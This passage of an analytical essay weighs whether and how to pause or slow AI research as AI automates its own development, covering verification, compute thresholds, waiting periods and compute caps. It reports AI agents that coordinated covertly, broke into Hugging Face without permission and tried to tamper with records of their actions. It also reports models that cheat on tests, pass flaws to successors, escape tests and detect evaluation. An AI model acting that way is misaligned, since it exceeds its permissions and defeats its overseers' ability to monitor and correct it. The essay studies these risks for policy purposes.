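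In largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think that defences might keep up with attacks, since AI could speed up both. Early experience with Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for securing important software, gives some reason for doubt. In its first weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

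Slow processes can also protect people. Even a superhuman AI might have to wait for laboratory results, specialised materials or a regulator's approval before it could build a dangerous new technology. These delays weaken the case for a pause when the threat depends on factories and supply chains, but they do little to weaken it when the threat is software that escapes its developers' control, because such software can spread over existing networks.

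### Inherited flaws and lost knowledge

Automated research can also pass a flaw from one model to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. They could do this without planning to. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to cheat on tests, and its developers have it write and score the practice tasks for its successor. If it overlooks some kinds of cheating, training will reward the successor for them. The successor could then pass the flaw on again when it writes the tasks for the model after that.

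Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks and that the rate doubles with each generation, reaching 32% after five. People would have five years to notice the trend and trace its cause if each generation took a year, but only about six months if each took five weeks. By then, fixing the problem might mean going back five generations to find a model that misbehaves rarely enough to start from.

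Nobody knows whether real flaws would grow in this way. Anthropic thinks today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks models could discover safety methods people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. It adds that people might fail to build the tools they would need to find out which of these was happening. That seems a good reason to want such tools before AI systems can build their successors on their own.

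People may meanwhile lose the knowledge they need to oversee the research. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. Another staff comment describes days when everything breaks and the writer has "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Automation is the main cause of this loss, which would happen even if automated research were slow. Speed makes it worse because people have less time to study each model before a new one replaces it. Chan and colleagues add that reliably using AI to oversee other AI is unsolved, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

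The third danger is that faster research could weaken checks on power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. If AI progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. Within a country, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate if the work of government were automated.

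Some of these checks could survive if leading technology spreads quickly to others. A pause that everyone observed would also keep a lead from growing, but it would not create new checks by itself.

### Amodei's change of mind

In 2023, Amodei objected that nobody could say what to do with the extra time a pause would provide. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Researchers interested in those problems therefore had very little to study, which was the point of Amodei's comparison with experiments on bacteria.

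By September 2026, Amodei thought current models were an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how to use the technology. His view of slowing down has changed, but he still opposes a full pause.

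Besides faster research, Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face that July. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

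Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast goes well beyond what happened in July, which is better evidence that oversight can be slow. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. If capabilities had been advancing ten times as fast, each month that OpenAI failed to notice would have brought ten months of progress at the actual pace.

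A sceptic could answer that OpenAI needed better security rather than slower research. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Better security could still be the remedy, but developing and checking it would also take time.

### What would people do with the time?

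The July staff statement quoted by Reece (2026) suggests using extra time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Brakel (2026), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, is more specific about when restrictions should end. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* calls on governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have done the work to make it safe, and meanwhile to invest in hardware that could help verify an agreement including China and the United States.

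Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of preparations. Governments would write emergency plans for a loss of control, fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and set legal limits on their own use of AI. The plans might take months. Some legal and physical safeguards could take years, so Chan and colleagues want work on them to begin now, before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

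Without such a programme, a pause could easily achieve nothing. A company might spend it preparing its next training run, and a legislature might treat the danger as over. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would help only if people used it to set up governance that would still reduce risk afterwards. Another points out that progress may partly catch up with the old trend once a pause ends, so the most dangerous period would come later but be shorter.

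A pause is especially easy to waste if it ends on a fixed date, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, because companies only have to wait. Developers would have a reason to do safety work if the pause ended only when they had met stated safety conditions. They could still try to meet weak conditions with little effort, so someone other than the companies would have to judge the results.

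### Couldn't AI speed up safety research too?

If AI sped up safety and capability research by the same factor, the gap between them would not widen. Safety research is also largely done on computers, and Claude agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one project about how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

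But the slowest part of a safety programme would still limit how soon the whole programme could finish. The table assumes that capabilities advance at ten times today's pace, that the programme would have taken six months without AI's help, and that AI makes some share of the work ten times as fast.

| Share of the safety programme that AI speeds up | Time the programme takes | Capability progress in that time, at today's pace |
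|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 5 years |
| Half | 3.3 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 90% | 1.1 months | Almost a year |
| All | 18 days | 6 months |

Even if AI speeds up 90% of the programme, capabilities would advance nearly twice as far by the time it ends as they would at today's pace of research. The remaining 10% could be hard to speed up, because it probably includes deciding whether to trust the results. For example, the agents' result in the supervision project did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A misaligned model could also produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, so people would have particular reason to check its work.

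Faster safety research can strengthen the case for a pause. In a year, people could complete two of these six-month programmes one after another, or ten if AI sped up 90% of the work. A pause that stopped capability research but let AI systems continue safety research would therefore produce much more safety research than the same pause would have in 2023. The pause's rules would have to separate the two kinds of research, which is difficult when a better training method can serve both.

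### Could a pause come too early?

A pause could keep safety researchers from studying the most dangerous behaviour, which may appear only in models more capable than today's. This objection was strong in 2023 but is weaker now, because current models already deceive, cheat and escape from tests, and a pause on building new models need not take away the existing ones. It still has some force against a very long pause at one level of capability, since researchers might learn a great deal in the first year and then run short of problems to find in today's models. Several shorter pauses, each at a higher level, would give them newer models to study but would also allow more dangerous models to exist.

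A premature pause could also weaken public support for pausing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks it was clear even then that a backlash was inevitable. If companies stopped for a year and nothing alarming turned up, they might find it much harder to win support for another pause.

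On the other hand, acceleration makes being late matter more. Starting a pause three months too early postpones three months of progress at today's pace, but if the pace has risen tenfold, starting three months too late lets through what would now take two and a half years. That favours pausing somewhat early, though not several years early. A good compromise would be to agree in advance on evidence that would trigger a pause, such as a measured rise in the pace of research or a serious escape by an AI system. Supporters could then point to evidence that everyone had already accepted as a warning. The evidence is already much better in 2026 than it was in 2023, because companies now have measurements of acceleration and real incidents to examine.

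### One or two years, or many?

Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small, so Amodei's one or two years would be far too short. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. That judgement already takes into account the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, plans that Lifland calls nebulous.

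Amodei and Lifland have partly different goals. In September, Amodei wrote that a year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Cutting a 20% risk to 5% would be a great reduction, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted high confidence that the system would be safe before anyone built it. In November, however, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which is closer to Lifland's goal and harder to achieve in so little time.

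Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this with little argument. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei has to believe that excellent engineering and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. They disagree about whether the same approach will work on systems much more capable than the people checking them.

How long the remaining safety work takes also depends on how much of it AI can do. Suppose it would take eight years without AI. If AI could do 90% of it ten times as fast, it would take about a year and a half, in line with Amodei's estimate. If AI could speed up only half of it, it would take almost four and a half years. Two people could therefore agree on the size of the problem and still disagree about whether a year or two is enough. Neither Amodei nor Lifland derives a figure from a list of unsolved problems,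 and nobody has shown that eight years is roughly right.

If the work takes many years, a one-year pause would still help with the parts people could finish, such as better monitoring and security. But it would not justify proceeding straight to superintelligence when the year ended.

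## Why would faster research make a pause harder to enforce?

In a pause of any length, each party must be able to trust that the others have stopped. Anthropic argued in June that this trust would be harder to establish for AI than for earlier technologies. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they need have many other uses. A developer that secretly continued while the others paused could also take the lead.

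Anthropic made these points about detection, which means noticing a breach. Verification is a higher standard, because each party must be able to confirm that the others are keeping the agreement. A government might notice one suspicious data centre and still not know whether there were others.

All of this would be true even if research never sped up. Faster research increases the reward for continuing in secret and leaves less time for anyone to respond.

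### The reward for cheating

Suppose every frontier developer agrees to stop, but one secretly continues for six months. At today's pace of research, it gains half a year of progress, and its rivals could probably catch up. At ten times that pace, it gains five years. To limit the gain to half a year, inspectors would have to catch the cheater within about 18 days.

This assumes that the cheater can use as many chips in secret as a leading company uses openly, which seems unlikely. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so a project with a tenth of the chips, both for running AI researchers and for their experiments, would make progress a tenth as fast. Even if a leading company could work at ten times today's pace, in six months the smaller project would make only the progress that takes six months today. Inspectors could therefore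 greatly reduce the reward for cheating by finding most of the hidden chips.

### Eroding thresholds

Many proposals define a forbidden training run by the compute it uses. For example, a rule might ban runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that such thresholds already appear in legislation and that proposals for international agreements generally set them lower.

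A threshold stays fixed while algorithms improve, so the compute needed for a given capability can fall below it. The table shows how much compute a capability would later need if it took 10²⁶ operations when the rule began. The sixfold rate is the main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The threefold rate is an older estimate used in the draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

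| Years after the rule begins | Operations needed if they fall threefold a year | Operations needed if they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

After five years at the sixfold rate, a company could reach the forbidden capability without breaking the rule, using about 0.013% of the compute it allowed. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster of chips worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to watch people's home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

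If research ran at ten times today's pace, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall sixfold about every five weeks. Under one treaty proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Ten such falls would take place between two annual meetings. Efficiency would probably hit some limit before the tenth, but two or three falls would be enough to make the old threshold useless.

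The erosion would be slower if many of the new algorithms worked well only in very large training runs, or if a pause covered research on algorithms as well as large runs, as Scher and colleagues propose. But if a pause covered research, inspectors would have to check what researchers were working on, which is harder than checking the size of a training run.

People also disagree about whether to count only the operations used in pretraining or to include those used in post-training and in running the finished model. A rule that counted only pretraining would let a company keep improving an existing model by reinforcement learning.

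### Would each side stop if the other did?

The table shows the choice facing two labs. Each number is how good the outcome is for a lab, and *T* is what a lab gets by racing while its rival pauses.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | Each gets 3 | Lab gets 0, rival gets *T* |
| Lab races | Lab gets *T*, rival gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

The game is the labs' prisoner's dilemma again if *T* is 4, but it is an assurance game if *T* is 2, meaning that each lab would stop if it were sure the other had stopped.

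Connor Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds more like an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a lab would keep going even if it were sure the other would slow down.

Even in an assurance game, faster research means that each lab needs stronger evidence about its rival before pausing. Suppose that *T* is 2 and that a lab thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better if *p* is above 50%. Now suppose that research is so fast that pausing alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 0. The lab would then have to be more than 86% sure that its rival will pause, even though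 the rewards for racing haven't changed.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the labs need a good chance of catching a cheat. Suppose that if inspectors catch one, the pause collapses and both labs get 1. With *T* at 4, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If faster research raises *T* to 10, the chance has to be above 78%.

Faster research does not necessarily raise *T*, though. A lab that trusts its own safety methods will see a bigger prize, but one that doesn't will see a greater risk of losing control. If both labs came to believe that racing was likely to end badly for the winner, a prisoner's dilemma could become an assurance game. Warnings about recursive self-improvement might therefore make a pause easier to agree on if both sides believed them.

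Investors affect these payoffs too. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown in September, and that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Governments may be reluctant to enforce a pause that would hurt the whole economy. Competition has already weakened Anthropic's promises. When the company loosened its safety policy, Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune.

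### Chips are easier to count than ideas

The best argument that a pause could be enforced is that automated research would need a great deal of compute. Chips are physical objects, and thousands of them need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips easier to control than data or algorithms.

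Only a few companies can make advanced chips. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, treats this supply chain as an obstacle, since a pause would be unenforceable without some control over it. The small number of factories would also help inspectors, who could start there and follow new chips. They would still have to find the chips that companies had already bought.

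The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in *My picture of the present in AI*, they would take almost two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's upper limit for a training run. If algorithms became six times as efficient, the same chips could match the result of such a run in about five months. A limit on chips gives inspectors time, but less of it if research on algorithms continues.

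If progress depends mainly on compute, counting chips is a good way to enforce a pause, though recursive self-improvement is also less likely to run away on a fixed supply of chips. But if software progress can accelerate without more chips, a pause is more urgent and counting them offers less protection. The evidence does not clearly favour either view, so a pause could not safely rely on chip counts alone.

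Even if software drives AI progress, a secret project would need chips to run its AI researchers. Inspectors who looked only for large training runs would miss most of that work, since final training runs use a minority of research and development compute. They would do better to account for everything that large data centres do.

### What would inspectors check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the work a country or company declares matches its description and follows the rules. They must also confirm that no undeclared work is taking place at known or hidden data centres.

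Suppose a data centre operator reports that its chips spent March training a medical model and answering customers' questions. Inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check whether the results match. They could then estimate the site's total computing from measurements such as power consumption, and compare it with the declared work. If the declared work made up only 80% of the total, the operator would have to explain the rest.

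Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. If fully developed, each could be enough by itself to verify compliance, so a cheater would have to get past all of them.

| Layer | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers whom one side may not trust |
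| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
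| Intelligence work | Governments gather their own evidence | Outsiders can't easily check it |

The last three depend on people and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. All six layers are meant for activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and may miss anything much smaller.

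Automated research would weaken the layers of enforcement that depend on people. A secret project today needs many skilled researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, which makes it practical to interview them. If AI systems did the work, a secret project might need only a few loyal people to supervise it, so inspectors would lose many potential witnesses. The reward for cheating would rise at the same time.

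They would also have to protect secrets, because neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors read its military data or copy its best model. Harack and colleagues propose that the two countries jointly build a neutral data centre. While a company's chips worked, they would produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string of characters that identifies the data without revealing them. The company would later send the data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there would check that the data matched the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

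Nobody can yet verify what data centres compute on the scale a pause would require. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on this were not verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. If that effort began now, it would end in late 2031, more than three years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Devices placed outside the chips could be ready much sooner and might take only several months of focused work, but new security features would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

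The MIRI draft treaty combines most of these methods. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that used about four times as many operations. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

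Scher and colleagues want countries to pause before anyone builds a model that can largely automate AI research. If such a model already exists, a ban on training is not enough, because someone could use the model to find algorithms that need less compute. Inspectors would also have to control how people run existing models, which is much more intrusive. Companies are now close enough to automating their research that this second case may be the more realistic one.

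### How good is the comparison with arms control?

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that verification of complex technologies is possible. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each allowed the other's inspectors onto its territory for 13 years. Many of the missiles travelled on trucks, which made them much harder to find than missiles in silos.

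But the treaty banned these missiles completely, so one photograph of a new missile could reveal a violation. An AI treaty would leave most chips in use, and a photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues think spying and satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival is building, but can't reliably show what the rival is doing with it. Inspectors would need the rival's cooperation, as they did for the missiles, and would have to learn much more sensitive information.

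Cheating on the INF Treaty would also have brought a much smaller reward. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so hiding a few missiles would hardly have changed the balance between them. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the United States, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification could be effective even if inspectors missed small violations. With automated research, even a small secret project could grow more capable every month, leaving less time to respond.

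The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how slow the response to a violation can be. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew only in 2019. That five-year delay was bad but tolerable for a class of missiles. If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, the same delay would allow fifty years of progress at today's rate.

The INF Treaty suggests that rivals can agree to intrusive inspections when both see an advantage in them, and that better verification methods can make new agreements possible. It is little evidence that anyone could set up an inspection system quickly, and Anthropic itself doubts that there is time to build one slowly.

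### What exists already

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to inspectors. Amodei calls embedding them the key step towards being able to verify promises to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had embedded six METR employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

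OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a limited area of work. The four organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could show whether a company was keeping its own promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. But the companies chose the evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. Chan and colleagues point to bank and nuclear regulators as models, but those regulators have legal powers that METR lacks. A rival also has to trust what the evaluators publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave access to their most capable internal models, and METR was able to say that almost nothing important to its conclusions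 was missing. Anthropic redacted METR's autumn assessment much more heavily. That might be acceptable in a public report, but a competitor would find it much harder to accept such a report as proof of a pause.

Embedded evaluators also can't see a secret project elsewhere. They might assure OpenAI that Anthropic had stopped, but they couldn't assure either company that a government had stopped.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, extends some outside checks to the rest of the American AI industry. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the deadlines do not limit how fast anyone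 develops AI. Auditors could help enforce a pause if a later law gave them the power to check whether companies were complying.

There is even less internationally. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help during an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, when each government might need to know quickly whether the other had ordered it. But each government chooses what to report, so a hotline can't reveal a secret project. Scher and colleagues propose starting with trust-building measures like this and working up to a treaty in stages.

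In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but the compact is still a proposal.

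### Who decides when to stop and start?

Even perfect inspectors would need clear rules to enforce. Anthropic has not proposed what should trigger a pause, what should end it or who should decide.

The trigger for a pause could be a dangerous capability, a serious incident or a measured rise in the pace of research. The last seems closest to the danger of recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to measure. METR had seen much of Anthropic's internal evidence, yet the two still disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed its own acceleration threshold. Two rival governments would probably find it harder to agree, especially if each feared that the other was timing the pause to its own advantage. An incident is easier to recognise, but it would trigger a pause only after something had gone wrong.

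Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. These are reasonable aims, but people could argue for years about whether researchers had met them. A country that expected to win the race afterwards would have a reason to declare success early, and one that expected to lose would have a reason to keep finding problems. Precise tests would leave less to argue about, but developers might learn to pass them without making their systems safe.

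Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would make the decisions, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A small council should act faster, but if its two members disagree, there is no majority. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports suspected violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to governments. This keeps inspectors out of political decisions, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a response.

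Whoever decides will also face suspicions of favouritism. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it liked. Huxiu's *Anthropic：AI 代码占比超 80%，执行力价格趋近零，人类价值转向判断力* (2026) compares Anthropic's June proposal to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after an international system of control was established. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The article argues that only the leading AI companies could afford verification and compliance, so a pause would protect their lead. Similar suspicions could keep China out of an agreement, and Goldstein thinks a global pause would be impossible without China.

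The faster research moves, the more progress a violator can make before a council rules on the case. If a council took three months to investigate a suspicious data centre where research ran at ten times today's pace, the site could make as much progress in that time as it would in two and a half years at today's pace. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads at data centres. The parties could agree in advance that credible evidence of a violation would automatically stop such work at the suspected site for a few weeks while inspectors investigated. False alarms would then delay an innocent company's work, so the parties would also have to agree on what counted as credible evidence and who could raise the alarm.

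## How much time would each way of slowing down buy?

Most proposals for slowing AI restrict only part of the work, so the delay depends on how easily a company can make progress with the rest. Estimates of the delay range from two or three days to about a year. Most come from the AI Futures Project, which simulates AI research with and without each measure. The group wants a long slowdown, and its simulations involve a lot of guesswork, so its figures are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

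Lifland gives most of the results for two milestones. The first is an AI system as good as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a company must keep using its older model for research. Suppose that each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and that every new model takes the same amount of research. If a company needs 120 days to build its second model with the first one's help, it needs 60 days to build the third with the second one's help. Under a 60-day waiting period, the company works at half speed for the first 60 days of each project. It does 30 days' worth of work in that time, so it loses 30 days.

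| Event | No waiting period | 60-day waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Company finishes first model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First model starts helping with research | Day 0 | Day 60 |
| Company finishes second model | Day 120 | Day 150 |
| Second model starts helping with research | Day 120 | Day 210 |
| Company finishes third model | Day 180 | Day 240 |

The delay adds a quarter to the time needed for the second model and half to the time needed for the third. A waiting period therefore matters more as research speeds up. It also matters more when each model is a bigger improvement. If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one, a 60-day wait would delay research by 54 days. However good the models get, the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, can't be shorter than the wait.

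Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the acceleration. On these figures, each day of waiting delays the first milestone by roughly a day and the second by a little under two days, so the 14-day wait has a small effect only because it is short.

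These are medians from very wide distributions. The simulation of the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that version, a company might release a series of updates to its own researchers, each too small to trigger the rule, and lose very little time.

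The rule also leaves people and older models free to look for better algorithms. The company has a more capable model than the one it is using, so it could speed up suddenly if it broke the rule.

### Delaying a pretraining run

Anthropic's other measure, putting off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's simulation. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

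The delay is so short because the rest of the research continues. Suppose the training run would have taken 90 days and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which is the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Six weeks of progress would make algorithms about 1.23 times as efficient, so the company could reach the same result in 73 days. It would finish 25 days late rather than 42. If algorithms were improving twice as fast, the run would take about 60 days and finish 12 days late.

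The company can also use its chips for experiments and post-training in the meantime, and apply what its researchers learn to the later run. Delaying one model may not delay its successors by much, because the research they depend on continues.

The comparison with the 14-day wait is slightly unfair, because the wait would apply repeatedly while the training delay happens once. Repeated training delays would add up, and six weeks may still be well worth having for the security and alignment work Anthropic wants to do. But postponing a training run does very little to slow recursive self-improvement unless the company also slows its other research.

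### Capping research compute

A research compute cap restricts all of that research at once. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's preferred version. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify each job by whether it helps improve capabilities, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. The company would then have to move compute from capability research to other uses, mainly safety research and serving customers.

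In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. It raises the share spent on customers from 19% to 51%, and the share spent on other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Much of the compute would therefore still earn money.

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. This is plausible. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by more than three-quarters, but if the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, 15% of next year's compute equals 60% of this year's. The company would regain nearly its old level of research compute after about a year.

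This also shows the weakness of a fixed percentage, which reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. To slow that growth, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that slower growth could have a large effect. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can complete. If that length now doubles about every 110 days, it would then double about every 220. But the model assumes that software can't drive an acceleration by itself, which is disputed.

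The group prefers caps partly because they affect so many parts of the loop. AI researchers, their experiments and the final training runs all need compute, so a company can't escape the cap by shifting effort from one to another. Larsen and Dean also argue that almost any other restriction would need similar records. Without them, a company could claim to observe a waiting period while using its new model on unreported chips.

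For an immediate slowdown, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute on running models and none on research.

Anything short of that requires someone to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They would also count customers' conversations that the company later trains on, because otherwise it could collect training data from its customers and report all the compute as customer service. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that would still slow progress if companies reframed their work to avoid it. They are willing to ignore work that uses little compute, which keeps the rule manageable but could let through a good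 idea that takes little compute to test.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time. But Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow progress enough. The study considers innovations one by one, whereas Larsen and Dean's cap would also limit the AI systems searching for them. Still, the study's findings are a good reason not to expect a cap to slow progress in exact proportion to the reduction in compute.

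Another objection is that safety research may need more compute more than it needs more time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can take compute for safety research from either its customers or its capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and taking compute from customers early on reduces it to 51%. Also cutting capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point, even under the best rule tested. This suggests that caps should come with a requirement to devote more compute to safety research. The result is weaker evidence against a long slowdown, because the model limits in advance how long any capability can be delayed.

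### Gates tied to proof of safety

Amodei sees more promise in capability gates. Once a model reached a certain capability level, its developer would have to improve safety and security to match before training or deploying it further. The government could block internal use as well as commercial release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

This follows from Amodei's view that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. A gate stops only the models that seem dangerous, while a compute cap slows careful and careless companies alike. A gate also rewards safety work, since a company with better evidence of safety gets through sooner.

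The AI Futures Project mainly objects that nobody can yet judge the evidence reliably. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks the science of assessing risk is too immature to avoid disputed decisions. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving, then at the usual 95% confidence level it could still misbehave in up to 3 of every 1,000 similar tasks. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and even those would be weak evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested.

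A regulator would then have to either demand proof that nobody can supply, which would turn the gate into a pause, or accept a company's best arguments. The delay could be anything from zero to many years, depending on who decides. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a promise to write a convincing safety case as easier to game than a numerical limit. This seems right for now, but a numerical limit gives companies no reason to make their models safer unless they can raise the limit by meeting a safety condition.

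### Limits on how well a model predicts text

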